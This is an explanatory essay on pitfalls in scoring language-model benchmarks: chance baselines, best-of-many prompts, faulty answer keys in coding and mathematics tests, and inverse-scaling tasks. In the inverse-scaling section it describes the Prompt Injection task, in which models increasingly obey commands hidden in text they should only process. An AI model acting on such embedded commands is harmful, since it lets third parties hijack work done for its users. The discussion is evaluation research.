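The last column gives each unreadable output 0.25 points, the average score for a random guess, so the correct chance level is 25% for all three models. Testers can also report the share of readable outputs alongside the score. Accuracy among readable outputs is less reliable on its own, because a model may give readable answers mainly on questions that are easy for it.

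### When most answers are "yes"

On a test where 70% of the right answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 70%. A larger model that gets 68% of both kinds of question right looks slightly worse, although it is the only one of the two that can tell them apart. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions. Here it is for four invented models of increasing size:

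| Model | Right on "yes" questions | Right on "no" questions | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Accuracy dips, stays flat and then jumps, while balanced accuracy rises throughout. Accuracy plateaus because the models lose as many points on "yes" questions as they gain on "no" questions.

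Balanced accuracy is noisy when one answer is rare. If only 5 of 100 questions have the answer "no", changing the model's answer to one of those 5 moves the score by 10 points. Like plain accuracy, it also does not reflect any knowledge that shifts the model's probabilities without changing its answer.

The majority label can also be too demanding a standard. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a linguistic atlas into questions such as whether a given language uses one word for both "hand" and "arm". Averaged over 192 features of language, these were the scores:

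| Model or strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 23.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 bn | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 bn | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% |
| Most common answer for each feature | 53.9% |

The team conclude that the models know broad patterns but not the details of particular languages. The comparison with 53.9% is harsh, however, because a guesser can reach that score only by knowing which answer is most common among the world's languages. That is itself linguistic knowledge, and the prompt doesn't provide it. GPT-4o also scored 69.8% on English but 25.4% on Maricopa, a language of Arizona, so its average is a poor guide to how well it knows any one language.

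Arčon and colleagues describe all three models as well above chance, but this overstates Gemma's lead of 1.2 points. If these three models were a scaling series, a reader who saw only the uniform baseline would conclude that the ability had begun to appear, while one who saw only the majority baseline would conclude that all three were worse than guessing.

### Right in every order

Some testers cancel out a preference for one letter by rotating the options and giving credit only if the model picks the right one in every rotation. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, do this in PoVisLE, a test with questions in Polish about pictures. A question with k options has k rotations, so someone who guesses afresh each time gets credit with probability

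$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}$$

For four options that is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Kołos's team give 0.38% as the random score for their multiple-choice questions.

Other guessers would do much worse or much better. One that always picks A would never get credit, because the right option comes first in only one of the rotations. One that picks an option for its content, say because a city's name sounds familiar, and sticks with it in every rotation would get credit for 1/k of the questions, or 25% with four options.

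Most models will fall somewhere in between. If a model sticks to one option's content on a share s of the questions and guesses afresh on the others, its expected score is

$$\frac{s}{k} + \frac{1-s}{k^{k}}$$

With four options, the score rises from 0.4% to 25% as s goes from 0 to 1. Scores on such a test could therefore rise steeply across a series of models merely because the larger ones guess more consistently.

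This changes how to read one of the team's checks, in which six model configurations got only the question and the options, without the pictures. They scored between 4% and 29% on multiple-choice questions. These questions have 4.3 options on average, so a consistent guesser would get roughly a quarter right, and 29% is only a little more than that. Comparing the scores with 0.38% instead would make even 4% look like considerable knowledge.

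### Answering without the question

The answer options can reveal which one is correct. The correct option may be longer or more precise than the others, or it may be the only plausible one. Kołos and colleagues cite *Artifacts or Abduction*, a 2024 study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, as evidence that language models can do quite well on multiple-choice tests when they see only the options.

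Kołos's team ran a related check on their own test by removing the question and leaving the picture and the options. The models still had to be right in every rotation:

| Model | Everything shown | Question removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 bn, with reasoning | 65.9% | 56.0% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 bn, without reasoning | 45.3% | 40.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 8.3 |

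The scores stayed high even though the team had used the same check while writing the test. If models got a question right more than about 60% of the time without seeing it, the writers reviewed it, for instance to make the wrong options more plausible.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question is sometimes using a real skill. If a picture shows a banknote and the options are four kings, a model that recognises the king hardly needs the question. Scores on this check may therefore reflect much of what the test was meant to measure.

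Reasoning raised the Qwen model's score by about 21 points when the question was shown and 16 when it was removed, so most of the gain didn't depend on the question. But on yes/no questions, removing the question lowered all the tested models' scores to between 45% and 53%, about what guessing would give.

Hints in the options can produce a plateau well above the usual chance level. If a share h of the questions can be answered from the options alone, a model that uses every hint and guesses on the rest scores

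$$h + \frac{1-h}{k}$$

If h is one third and there are four options, that score is 50%. A scaling curve might climb from 25% to 50% as models learn to spot the hints, then stay flat until they start to solve the questions themselves. The 50% would look like half the ability, even though the models could not yet solve any of the questions themselves.

### The best of many guesses

Reporting the best score from many prompts also raises the chance level, so Yauney and Mimno compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers.

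Let F(j) be the probability that one guesser gets at most j of the n questions right. If the guessers are independent, the probability that none of them gets more than j right is F(j) multiplied by itself t times. The best one therefore gets more than j right with probability 1 − F(j)^t. Adding this up over all j gives the expected number of right answers for the best guesser, and dividing by n turns it into an accuracy:

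$$\text{expected best accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1-F(j)^{t}\right)$$

With two yes/no questions and two guessers, F(0) is 1/4 and F(1) is 3/4. The formula gives an expected best score of (15/16 + 7/16)/2, or about 69%, compared with 50% for a single guesser.

Real tests are longer, but the effect remains large. Yauney and Mimno calculate that on 100 two-option questions, the best of 10 random guessers would have an expected score of 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same expected best score. On a four-option test with 32 questions, the best of 10 would be expected to score about 37% and the best of 200 about 47%.

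Trying more prompts on small models than on large ones can therefore flatten a scaling curve. If a tester reports the best of 200 prompts for a small model that only guesses, but tries a single prompt on a larger model that knows enough to score 47%, the curve will show no progress.

Yauney and Mimno applied their baseline to 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. They used three open models with about 7 billion parameters and a version of each that was trained to follow instructions, all compressed to make the tasks harder for them. For each model and task they tried up to 200 prompts with different solved examples, separately for prompts with one, two and four examples. That made 288 experiments:

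- In 255 of them, the best prompt beat the usual chance level.
- In 199, it also beat the expected best of the random guessers.
- The other 56, or 22% of the apparent successes, were no better than a lucky guesser.

Five tasks, including identifying languages, spotting logical fallacies and guessing films from emojis, accounted for 51 of the 56. On about nine of the other tasks, the two baselines rarely gave different results, so the usual chance level is not misleading for every task.

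The standard chance baseline is also less misleading when testers use fewer prompts or more questions. Yauney and Mimno reanalyzed results from Mizrahi's team, who had taken the best of 10 instructions. Only 3.3% of the apparent successes on BIG-bench Hard, and 6.0% on an easier selection of tasks, fell below the stronger baseline. The share was 9.8% for results from Sclar's team, who used 320 formats but 1,000 questions per task.

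The stronger baseline is an average, so the best of several random guessers will often exceed it. Judging a particular result requires the probability that the best guesser does at least as well. If a model gets 13 of 32 four-option questions right with a single prompt, the probability of scoring at least that high by guessing is about 4%. If 13 is the best score from 10 prompts, the probability is about 32%.

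The baseline can also be too strict. Ten prompts for the same model usually lead to many of the same answers, so the best of them is less likely to score high by luck than the best of ten independent guessers. Yauney and Mimno leave this problem to later work, but scoring the chosen prompt on a separate set of questions avoids it. When they scored prompts this way, the best prompt beat the usual chance level 73% of the time.

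Readers of published results often can't calculate the stronger baseline. Yauney and Mimno took a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 that used solved examples in prompts. Three said they reported results for the best of several prompts, and only one of those said how many times it had used the test questions.

### Correcting a score for chance

To compare tests with different chance levels, one can rescale an accuracy a with the chance level c:

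$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Correcting for chance rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. The correction assumes that a model can answer a share κ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If guessing has accuracy c, the model's overall accuracy is κ + (1 − κ)c, and solving for κ gives the corrected score. Scores of 40% on a four-option test and 60% on a two-option test both become 20%.

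The correction for chance can't reveal a hidden rise if the chance level c is the same for every model, because it only shifts and rescales the curve, leaving flat sections flat. It also amplifies noise, doubling it on a two-option test.

Correcting for guessing misleads when a model does something other than know the answer or guess among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options on every question, and then guesses, scores 50%. Its corrected score is 33%, as if it knew a third of the answers, although it knows none for certain. Using the wrong chance level, c, is worse. A model that guesses at random and gives readable outputs 60% of the time scores 15%, so setting c to 25% gives a corrected score of (15 − 25)/75, or −13%. Setting negative results to zero would hide this mistake and inflate other scores, since a pure guesser would then average about 2% instead of 0 on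 100 four-option questions.

The usual correction for chance divides the lead over the baseline by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. Arčon's team divide it by the baseline itself, which can reverse a comparison. By their formula, a 10-point lead is a gain of 40% over a baseline of 25% and 13% over a baseline of 75%. The usual correction gives 13% and 40% respectively.

### Mistakes in the answer key

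At the top of the scale, the answer key sets the limit. If 8% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the point on those questions. With the mistakes spread evenly, the recorded score is about 92% of the true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Recorded score | Share of recorded failures that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.8% | 42% |
| 96% | 88.3% | 66% |
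| 99% | 91.1% | 89% |

The true error rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, but the recorded rate has only about halved, from 17.2% to 8.9%, so recorded accuracy appears to level off at about 91%. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their recorded failures.

Answer-key errors hardly matter at lower accuracies. With 8% of the answers in the key wrong, a true accuracy of 30% would be measured as 27.6%, so these errors can't explain a plateau at 30% or 50%.

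A faulty answer key can make a better model score lower than a worse one if the wrong reference answers are popular misconceptions. Suppose 8% of a test's questions have such answers. A model that gets 96% of the sound questions right and repeats the misconception on half of the faulty ones scores 0.92 × 96% + 0.08 × 50%, or 92.3%. A better model that gets 99% of the sound questions right but repeats the misconception on only 5% of the faulty ones scores 91.5%.

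### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and has to write a repair. Automatic tests that the model doesn't see then check the repair, so they serve as the answer key. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed the faulty ones.

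The best score then rose by only 6 points in half a year, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tests were responsible. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, which is 82 problems:

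- In 49, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a working repair with a different name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for more than the description asked. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, and the table above shows why the share is so high in such a selection. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole set of 500, but the audit doesn't show how many of the 362 problems outside that selection have faults. Tests that accept bad repairs would mostly be in that group, among the problems that o3 solved.

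If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then be a rise from 90% to 97% of the remaining problems, and the slowdown would be spurious.

But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen material about them in training. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced that setting. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original repairs or the exact wording of the descriptions for some problems.

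Remembered solutions raise the score and overly strict tests lower it, so the recorded figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI published no corrected scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

That recommendation lasted less than half a year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of those to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five for each problem, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken. The engineers looked only at flagged problems, so there may be more broken ones.

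The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above the 70% ceiling one might expect on a test with 30% broken problems. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 problems, but by the engineers' count only 482 of the test's problems are sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken problems, even if it solved every sound one.

Some of those probably had tests that were too lax. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 problems. Even if the model passed all of them, it also passed at least 36 others whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

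The ceiling therefore depends on which way each problem is broken and on what the models have seen in training, so it can't be calculated from the number of broken problems alone. OpenAI again gave no corrected scores and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

### A corrected mathematics test

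The research organisation Epoch AI instead repaired its test, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems divided into Tiers 1 to 3 and a research-level Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems.

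According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 295 in the lower tiers and 43 in Tier 4.

The correction raised scores and left the ranking of the models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch's announcements. This would be expected if the old key had marked right answers wrong and the faults had affected all the models about equally. In that case, the old scores were the new ones multiplied by a constant below one, which keeps the order the same but makes every gain look smaller.

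Scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable. A model that solved 20 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 scored 40%. If all 20 are among the 43 that remain, it now scores 47% without having solved anything new. A plot that used the original scores for older models and the corrected version for newer ones would show a jump partly caused by the correction. Epoch has rescored a selection of earlier models on the corrected version, so at least those can be compared fairly with newer models.

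## Inverse scaling that depends on the prompt or reverses in larger models

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, often to well below chance. A model that scores 20% on a long test with two options per question must be picking the wrong answer systematically, because bad luck can't explain a score that low. To do that, it must have learned something that smaller models have not.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

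The best-known collection of such tasks comes from a public contest, which ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022 according to the organisers' announcement, *Inverse scaling prize second round winners*. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. Each entry needed at least 300 test items and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers ran the entries on Anthropic and DeepMind models that the entrants couldn't use, to catch tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also had people answer a sample from each winning task, because anyone can produce inverse scaling by swapping "true" and "false" in an answer key. These people agreed with the key at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

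The prizes ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. Out of 99 entries, 11 won a third prize and none won anything higher, largely because the entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter in real use. McKenzie and colleagues sort the 11 winners by four likely causes:

| Likely cause | Task | What the model has to do | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, errors included | Correct the error |
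| Strong prior | Memo Trap | Give a famous quote a new ending | Give the usual ending |
| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a new definition, such as π = 462 | Use the usual definition |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Treat a command inside a text as mere text | Obey the command |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept a valid "if ... then" argument | Reject it, as people often do |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue the pattern |
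| Distractor task | NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Ignore the "not" |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places |
| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that helps to explain something | Pick a fact already given |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its result |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation | Copy the latest example's answer |

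A strong prior is a prediction learned in training that overrides the prompt. The more text a model has been trained on, the more strongly it predicts "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow", even when the prompt instructs it to write "heavy". Unwanted imitation occurs when the training text contains the mistake, so a model that predicts text better also reproduces the mistake more accurately.

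Small models can do well on such tasks for uninteresting reasons. On Resisting Correction, the smallest PaLM model repeated faulty sentences verbatim 93% of the time, probably because it was less sure what the corrected version would be. In two series of models, training to follow instructions made performance on this task fall more steeply as the models got larger.

### Ten correct examples of the wrong rule

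Each prompt in Hindsight Neglect contains ten solved examples about bets. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250. He plays and wins $250. The model has to say whether each of them made the right decision, and the correct rule is to look at the expected value, the average result over many such bets:

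- Michael: 0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55, so the answer is no.
- David: 0.30 × (−5) + 0.70 × 250 = +$173.50, so the answer is yes.

Both answers also follow from a much simpler rule, which is to say yes if the person won money. The same is true of the other eight examples. In the test question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected value is −$46.70, so the correct answer is no, but the simpler rule gives yes.

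The ten examples give no reason to prefer the correct rule. Let V be the rule about expected value and O the rule about the outcome. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between them after the examples are

$$\frac{P(V \mid \text{examples})}{P(O \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(V)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid V)}{P(\text{answers} \mid O)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(O)}$$

because both rules produce the same ten answers. A model that finds outcomes easier to read than odds will therefore go on using outcomes, however many examples of this kind it sees. Small models notice neither pattern and score about 50%. Somewhat larger ones pick up the outcome rule, and their scores fall below chance from about 10²² training operations.

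A single example in which the outcome and the odds disagree would rule out the simple rule of judging by the outcome. When researchers at Google added one to the prompt, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 62.5%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's rose only from 20.0% to 21.3%. The misleading examples therefore only partly explain the smaller model's low accuracy. It may have been unable to work out or apply the correct rule.

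### Knowing the fact and missing the "not"

NeQA consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions to which a program has added the word "not". In one item, the question is what a beagle is *not* a type of, and the options are "dog" (A) and "pigeon" (B). A model that has learned that beagles are dogs but answers as if the "not" were absent picks A and is always wrong, whereas a model that has learned nothing about beagles guesses and is right half the time.

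A simple formula describes the effect. Let k be the share of questions on which the model knows the underlying fact and can use the answer letters, and let m be the share of those on which it takes the "not" into account. If it guesses on all the others, its score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) + km$$

More knowledge raises this score only if m is above one half. Below that, every additional fact the model learns costs it points. Four invented models show the resulting curve:

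| Model | Knows the fact (k) | Notices "not" (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 41% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 93% |

Model 2 scores worst although it knows far more than model 1, so a score below chance can be a sign of progress. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model got 29% on NeQA, which by this formula means it knew the fact behind at least 42% of the questions. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from learning to answer with letters, since McKenzie and colleagues observe that the smaller models don't seem able to handle the format.

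### Reversals in PaLM

The formula suggests that scores should recover once models are good enough to do the real task. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this by giving the 11 tasks to four PaLM models, the largest of which had taken about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Six tasks had U-shaped curves, four remained inverse and one rose throughout. These are the scores on the ten tasks that use accuracy. The last column shows what the largest model scored with one extra solved example, which differed from question to question:

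| Task | 1 bn | 8 bn | 62 bn | 540 bn | Classed as | 540 bn, extra example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped | 84.1% |
| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped | 74.2% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped | 98.4% |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped | 50.5% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped | 52.7% |
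| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped | 57.8% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse | 69.1% |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | Inverse | 47.9% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | Inverse | 24.4% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Rising | 89.6% |

McKenzie and colleagues reply that the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The table supports this, and the same is true of Modus Tollens, where the largest model scored 76% and the smallest 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this themselves and add that a U-shaped curve does not mean that a task is solved. "U-shaped" means only that the score has started to rise again after falling, and on four of the six tasks it had not returned to the level of the small models.

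Two of those four shortfalls deserve little weight. On NeQA, the largest model is 3.7 points behind the smallest, but the test has only 300 questions and the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. On Modus Tollens, the right answer is always "yes", so a model can get 100% by always answering "yes". The largest model clearly remained worse only on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction.

Wei and colleagues used modified prompts in the first version of their paper but later switched to the contest's exact wording, so the figures above are comparable in prompt wording. Each curve has only four models, so one wrong number can change its shape and its label, as two corrections to the paper show. An early version reported too few U-shaped tasks because someone had swapped two of the 62-billion-parameter model's scores. A later version labelled Redefine as inverse scaling even with an extra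 example because of an error in the contest's data.

The smallest model also trained on less data than the others, 40 billion tokens rather than 780 billion, so the second model took about 150 times as much computation to train as the first. Performance could have risen or fallen at any point between the two.

### What one example changes

With an extra solved example in the prompt, scaling on the four inverse tasks became flat for Redefine and U-shaped for Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression and Prompt Injection. The larger models therefore had some ability to do these tasks that the original prompt hadn't brought out.

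But the choice of example matters. Wei and colleagues also tried using the same handwritten example for every question instead of a different random one for each. The largest model's score on Pattern Match Suppression then fell from 24.4% to 0.2%, and inverse scaling returned. The random examples came from the test itself, so they may have been more like the questions.

The contest organisers tried up to 72 examples on models from Anthropic and DeepMind. More examples improved the trend on most tasks. On Sig Figs, however, they made every model worse. On Resisting Correction, scores rose with the first examples but fell again at the largest numbers.

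Showing the model an example with written reasoning often helped more than a plain example. On NeQA, the largest PaLM model went from 61.7% with a plain example to 89.0% with the same example plus reasoning. The scoring also changed, from comparing the probabilities of the listed options to checking the model's written answer for an exact match, so the prompt wasn't the only difference. On Resisting Correction, the smallest model's score dropped from 96.1% to 0.8% with reasoning, which turned a nearly flat curve into a steep rise. Wei and colleagues likewise attribute the new upward trend on Redefine mainly to small models doing worse. On Sig Figs, the largest model's score fell from 72.8% to 32.5% with reasoning.

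In the conference version of *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) add that telling a model to reason step by step, without showing it an example, helped little on these tasks.

### GPT-4 and the trends that remained

GPT-4 reversed several more of the trends. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. OpenAI gave McKenzie and colleagues GPT-4 results on five other tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and did well on Into the Unknown, where every other model series had ended below chance. It at least scored above zero on Pattern Match Suppression.

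On Memo Trap, though, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, and McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether it belongs on the same curve as its predecessors. Its successes on other tasks show that a language model can do them, but not that scale alone was responsible.

Some causes of inverse scaling may be easier to overcome than others. McKenzie and colleagues find recovery plausible for distractor tasks and misleading examples, because a more capable model can learn to notice a "not" or recognize misleading examples. They find the outcome harder to predict for strong priors and unwanted imitation, because further training on text strengthens the expectations that cause the errors. Memo Trap fits this view, but Modus Tollens, the only winning task they attribute to unwanted imitation, doesn't.

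Researchers expected models to keep becoming more susceptible to prompt injection as they scaled, obeying commands hidden in text that they should only process. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, as they learned to copy or capitalise text, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including those they should have ignored. Instruction training probably added to the problem, since the models that received it had the highest losses.

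PaLM's loss on the correct continuation rose from 0.3 in the smallest model to 2.2 in the 62-billion-parameter model, then fell to 1.7 in the largest. The probability of that continuation therefore dropped from about 74% to 11%, then recovered slightly to 18%. With an extra example, the largest model's loss fell to 0.4, still above the smallest model's 0.1, so the trend shrank but didn't disappear. Loss may also exaggerate the trend, because it rises as a model becomes more confident in the same wrong answer. The models tested all date from 2022 or earlier, so the results can't show how susceptible current models are.

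### Finding what one looks for

The contest sought tasks on which larger models score worse. Entrants could test ideas on GPT-3 and discard those that didn't work, and the judges then looked for a nearly steady decline across the available models. A task on which scores had already started to rise by the size of GPT-3 would have had little chance of winning. Any recovery on the winning tasks would therefore appear only in models larger than those the judges had, so it isn't surprising that scores on several of them recovered in the next larger model.

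For the same reason, the 11 winners out of 99 entries don't show how common inverse scaling is. In BIG-bench, performance got worse with scale on only 5 of 210 tasks. This is a better estimate, although the BIG-bench organisers also favoured hard tasks.

The choice of metric can also create inverse scaling. One of the contest's metrics, which no winner used, compared a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. McKenzie and colleagues warn that if models improve faster on one version than the other, the gap between the two scores grows, which can look like a growing bias even though both scores are rising.

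When prompts contained code with subtle bugs, larger versions of OpenAI's programming model Codex wrote more correct programs than smaller ones, but the bugs also lowered their scores by more compared with clean prompts. To use invented numbers, scores might rise from 20% to 60% on clean prompts and from 15% to 40% on buggy ones. The gap would grow from 5 points to 20, but the larger model would still score higher on both.

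### Would shorter answers help large models?

Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks would matter more than on tasks built to trip models up. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that it exists and that the prompt causes it. He gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. On 115 problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 points. (Large models were ahead on 48.1% of the problems.)

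He then tested three small and four large models on the 115 problems with the original prompts and with prompts that asked for short answers:

| Models | Original prompt | Short answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.4% | 81.3% | −3.1 |
| Large | 40.2% | 66.5% | +26.3 |
| Gap | 44.2 | 14.8 | −29.4 |

Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much, and that standard prompts therefore hide some of their ability. The change in scores is large, but it has at least two other explanations.

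One explanation for the large models' improvement with the new prompt is regression to the mean. The 115 problems are those on which the large models happened to do badly, and some of that was bad luck, which a new prompt would not repeat. Luck has much more effect on an average over few models, so the small models' loss of only 3.1 points does not show that luck played a minor role in the large models' results. The paper's text mentions 10 small and 11 large models, but its list of models contains 19 with up to 10 billion parameters and only 4 with 70 billion or more, all of them versions of Llama 3.

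Suppose that 19 small models get 75% of problems right and 4 large ones get 90%, and that each model misses problems at random. The large models are then better by 15 points on every problem. Even so, the small models will come out more than 5 points ahead on about one problem in eight, simply because one or two of the four large models missed it. On those problems, the large models would average 64% and the small ones 83%. On a fresh attempt, the large models would gain 26 points and the small ones would lose 8. Luck alone can thus produce a lopsided change much like the one in the experiment. (Real models tend to miss the same problems, so the effect would be weaker in practice.)

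This also undermines the paper's significance tests for the original gap. They compare small and large models on problems chosen because the small models did better, so a significant difference was almost guaranteed.

Hakim was also selective in choosing models for the second experiment. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, fall below the paper's own cutoff of 70 billion. He acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overlong answers, which is why the gap started at 44.2 points instead of 28.4. He therefore treats the two-thirds reduction as an upper bound.

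The results by benchmark point to the other explanation, the form of the answer:

| Benchmark | Problems | Gap, original prompt | Gap, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The first three are multiple-choice tests. Their original prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the short-answer prompt also included an instruction to give a letter. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it found no letter, so a model that answered correctly in words with the first prompt could have scored zero, then full marks with the second. A gap of 71.4 points on ARC-Easy, a set of easy school science questions, means the large models got at most 28.6% right, about what guessing would get. Answers the program couldn't read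 seem a more likely reason than too much thinking.

BoolQ supports this reading, because its original prompt already restricted answers to "Yes" or "No" and its gap did not shrink. Hakim argues instead that BoolQ questions require the model to connect several sentences of a passage, which makes longer answers useful. BoolQ is also some evidence against regression to the mean as an explanation, since he selected its problems the same way as the others.

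He checked the scoring program by hand on 200 random answers and found it correct on 98.5% of them. But if only 7.7% of the problems were inverse, about 15 of those answers would have come from them, too few to establish that the program scored inverse problems accurately. His classification of errors is also inconclusive. He attributed 76% of the large models' failures on GSM8K to excessive reasoning, but only 43% on ARC-Easy and 41% on CommonsenseQA, the two benchmarks with the widest original gaps.

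GSM8K offers the best evidence that brevity itself helps, because its answers are numbers and neither prompt involves letters. On that benchmark, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead when prompted to be brief. But this result comes from only 13 problems, all selected because large models had done badly on them, so it justifies little more than running a larger experiment. The study does establish that the small models' lead depended heavily on the prompt. Asking for a letter in every prompt and varying only the length of the answer would show whether verbosity caused the large models to do worse.

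### Longer reasoning in the same model

Gema and colleagues (2025) report a different kind of inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. The horizontal axis shows how much the model writes before it answers, while its parameters and training stay the same. Accuracy can fall along this axis even if larger models do better at every length of reasoning, so the curve is not evidence about the effect of model size. Models may also write more about harder problems, in which case accuracy could fall with length even if the extra reasoning helped. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty requires varying the length on the same problems.

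## Long tasks, output limits and test harnesses

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Agents take actions, such as running a program or making a move in a game, and read the results. Both can need hundreds of steps, and one mistake can spoil the outcome, so the chances of getting each step right multiply, as they did for the tokens of a long answer. The harness also matters more in a long task, because it determines how much of the model's earlier work remains in its input.

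### Step accuracy and task length

Suppose that every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the length of task that the model completes with that probability:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When p is close to 1, the length at s = 0.5 is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

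| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.004% |
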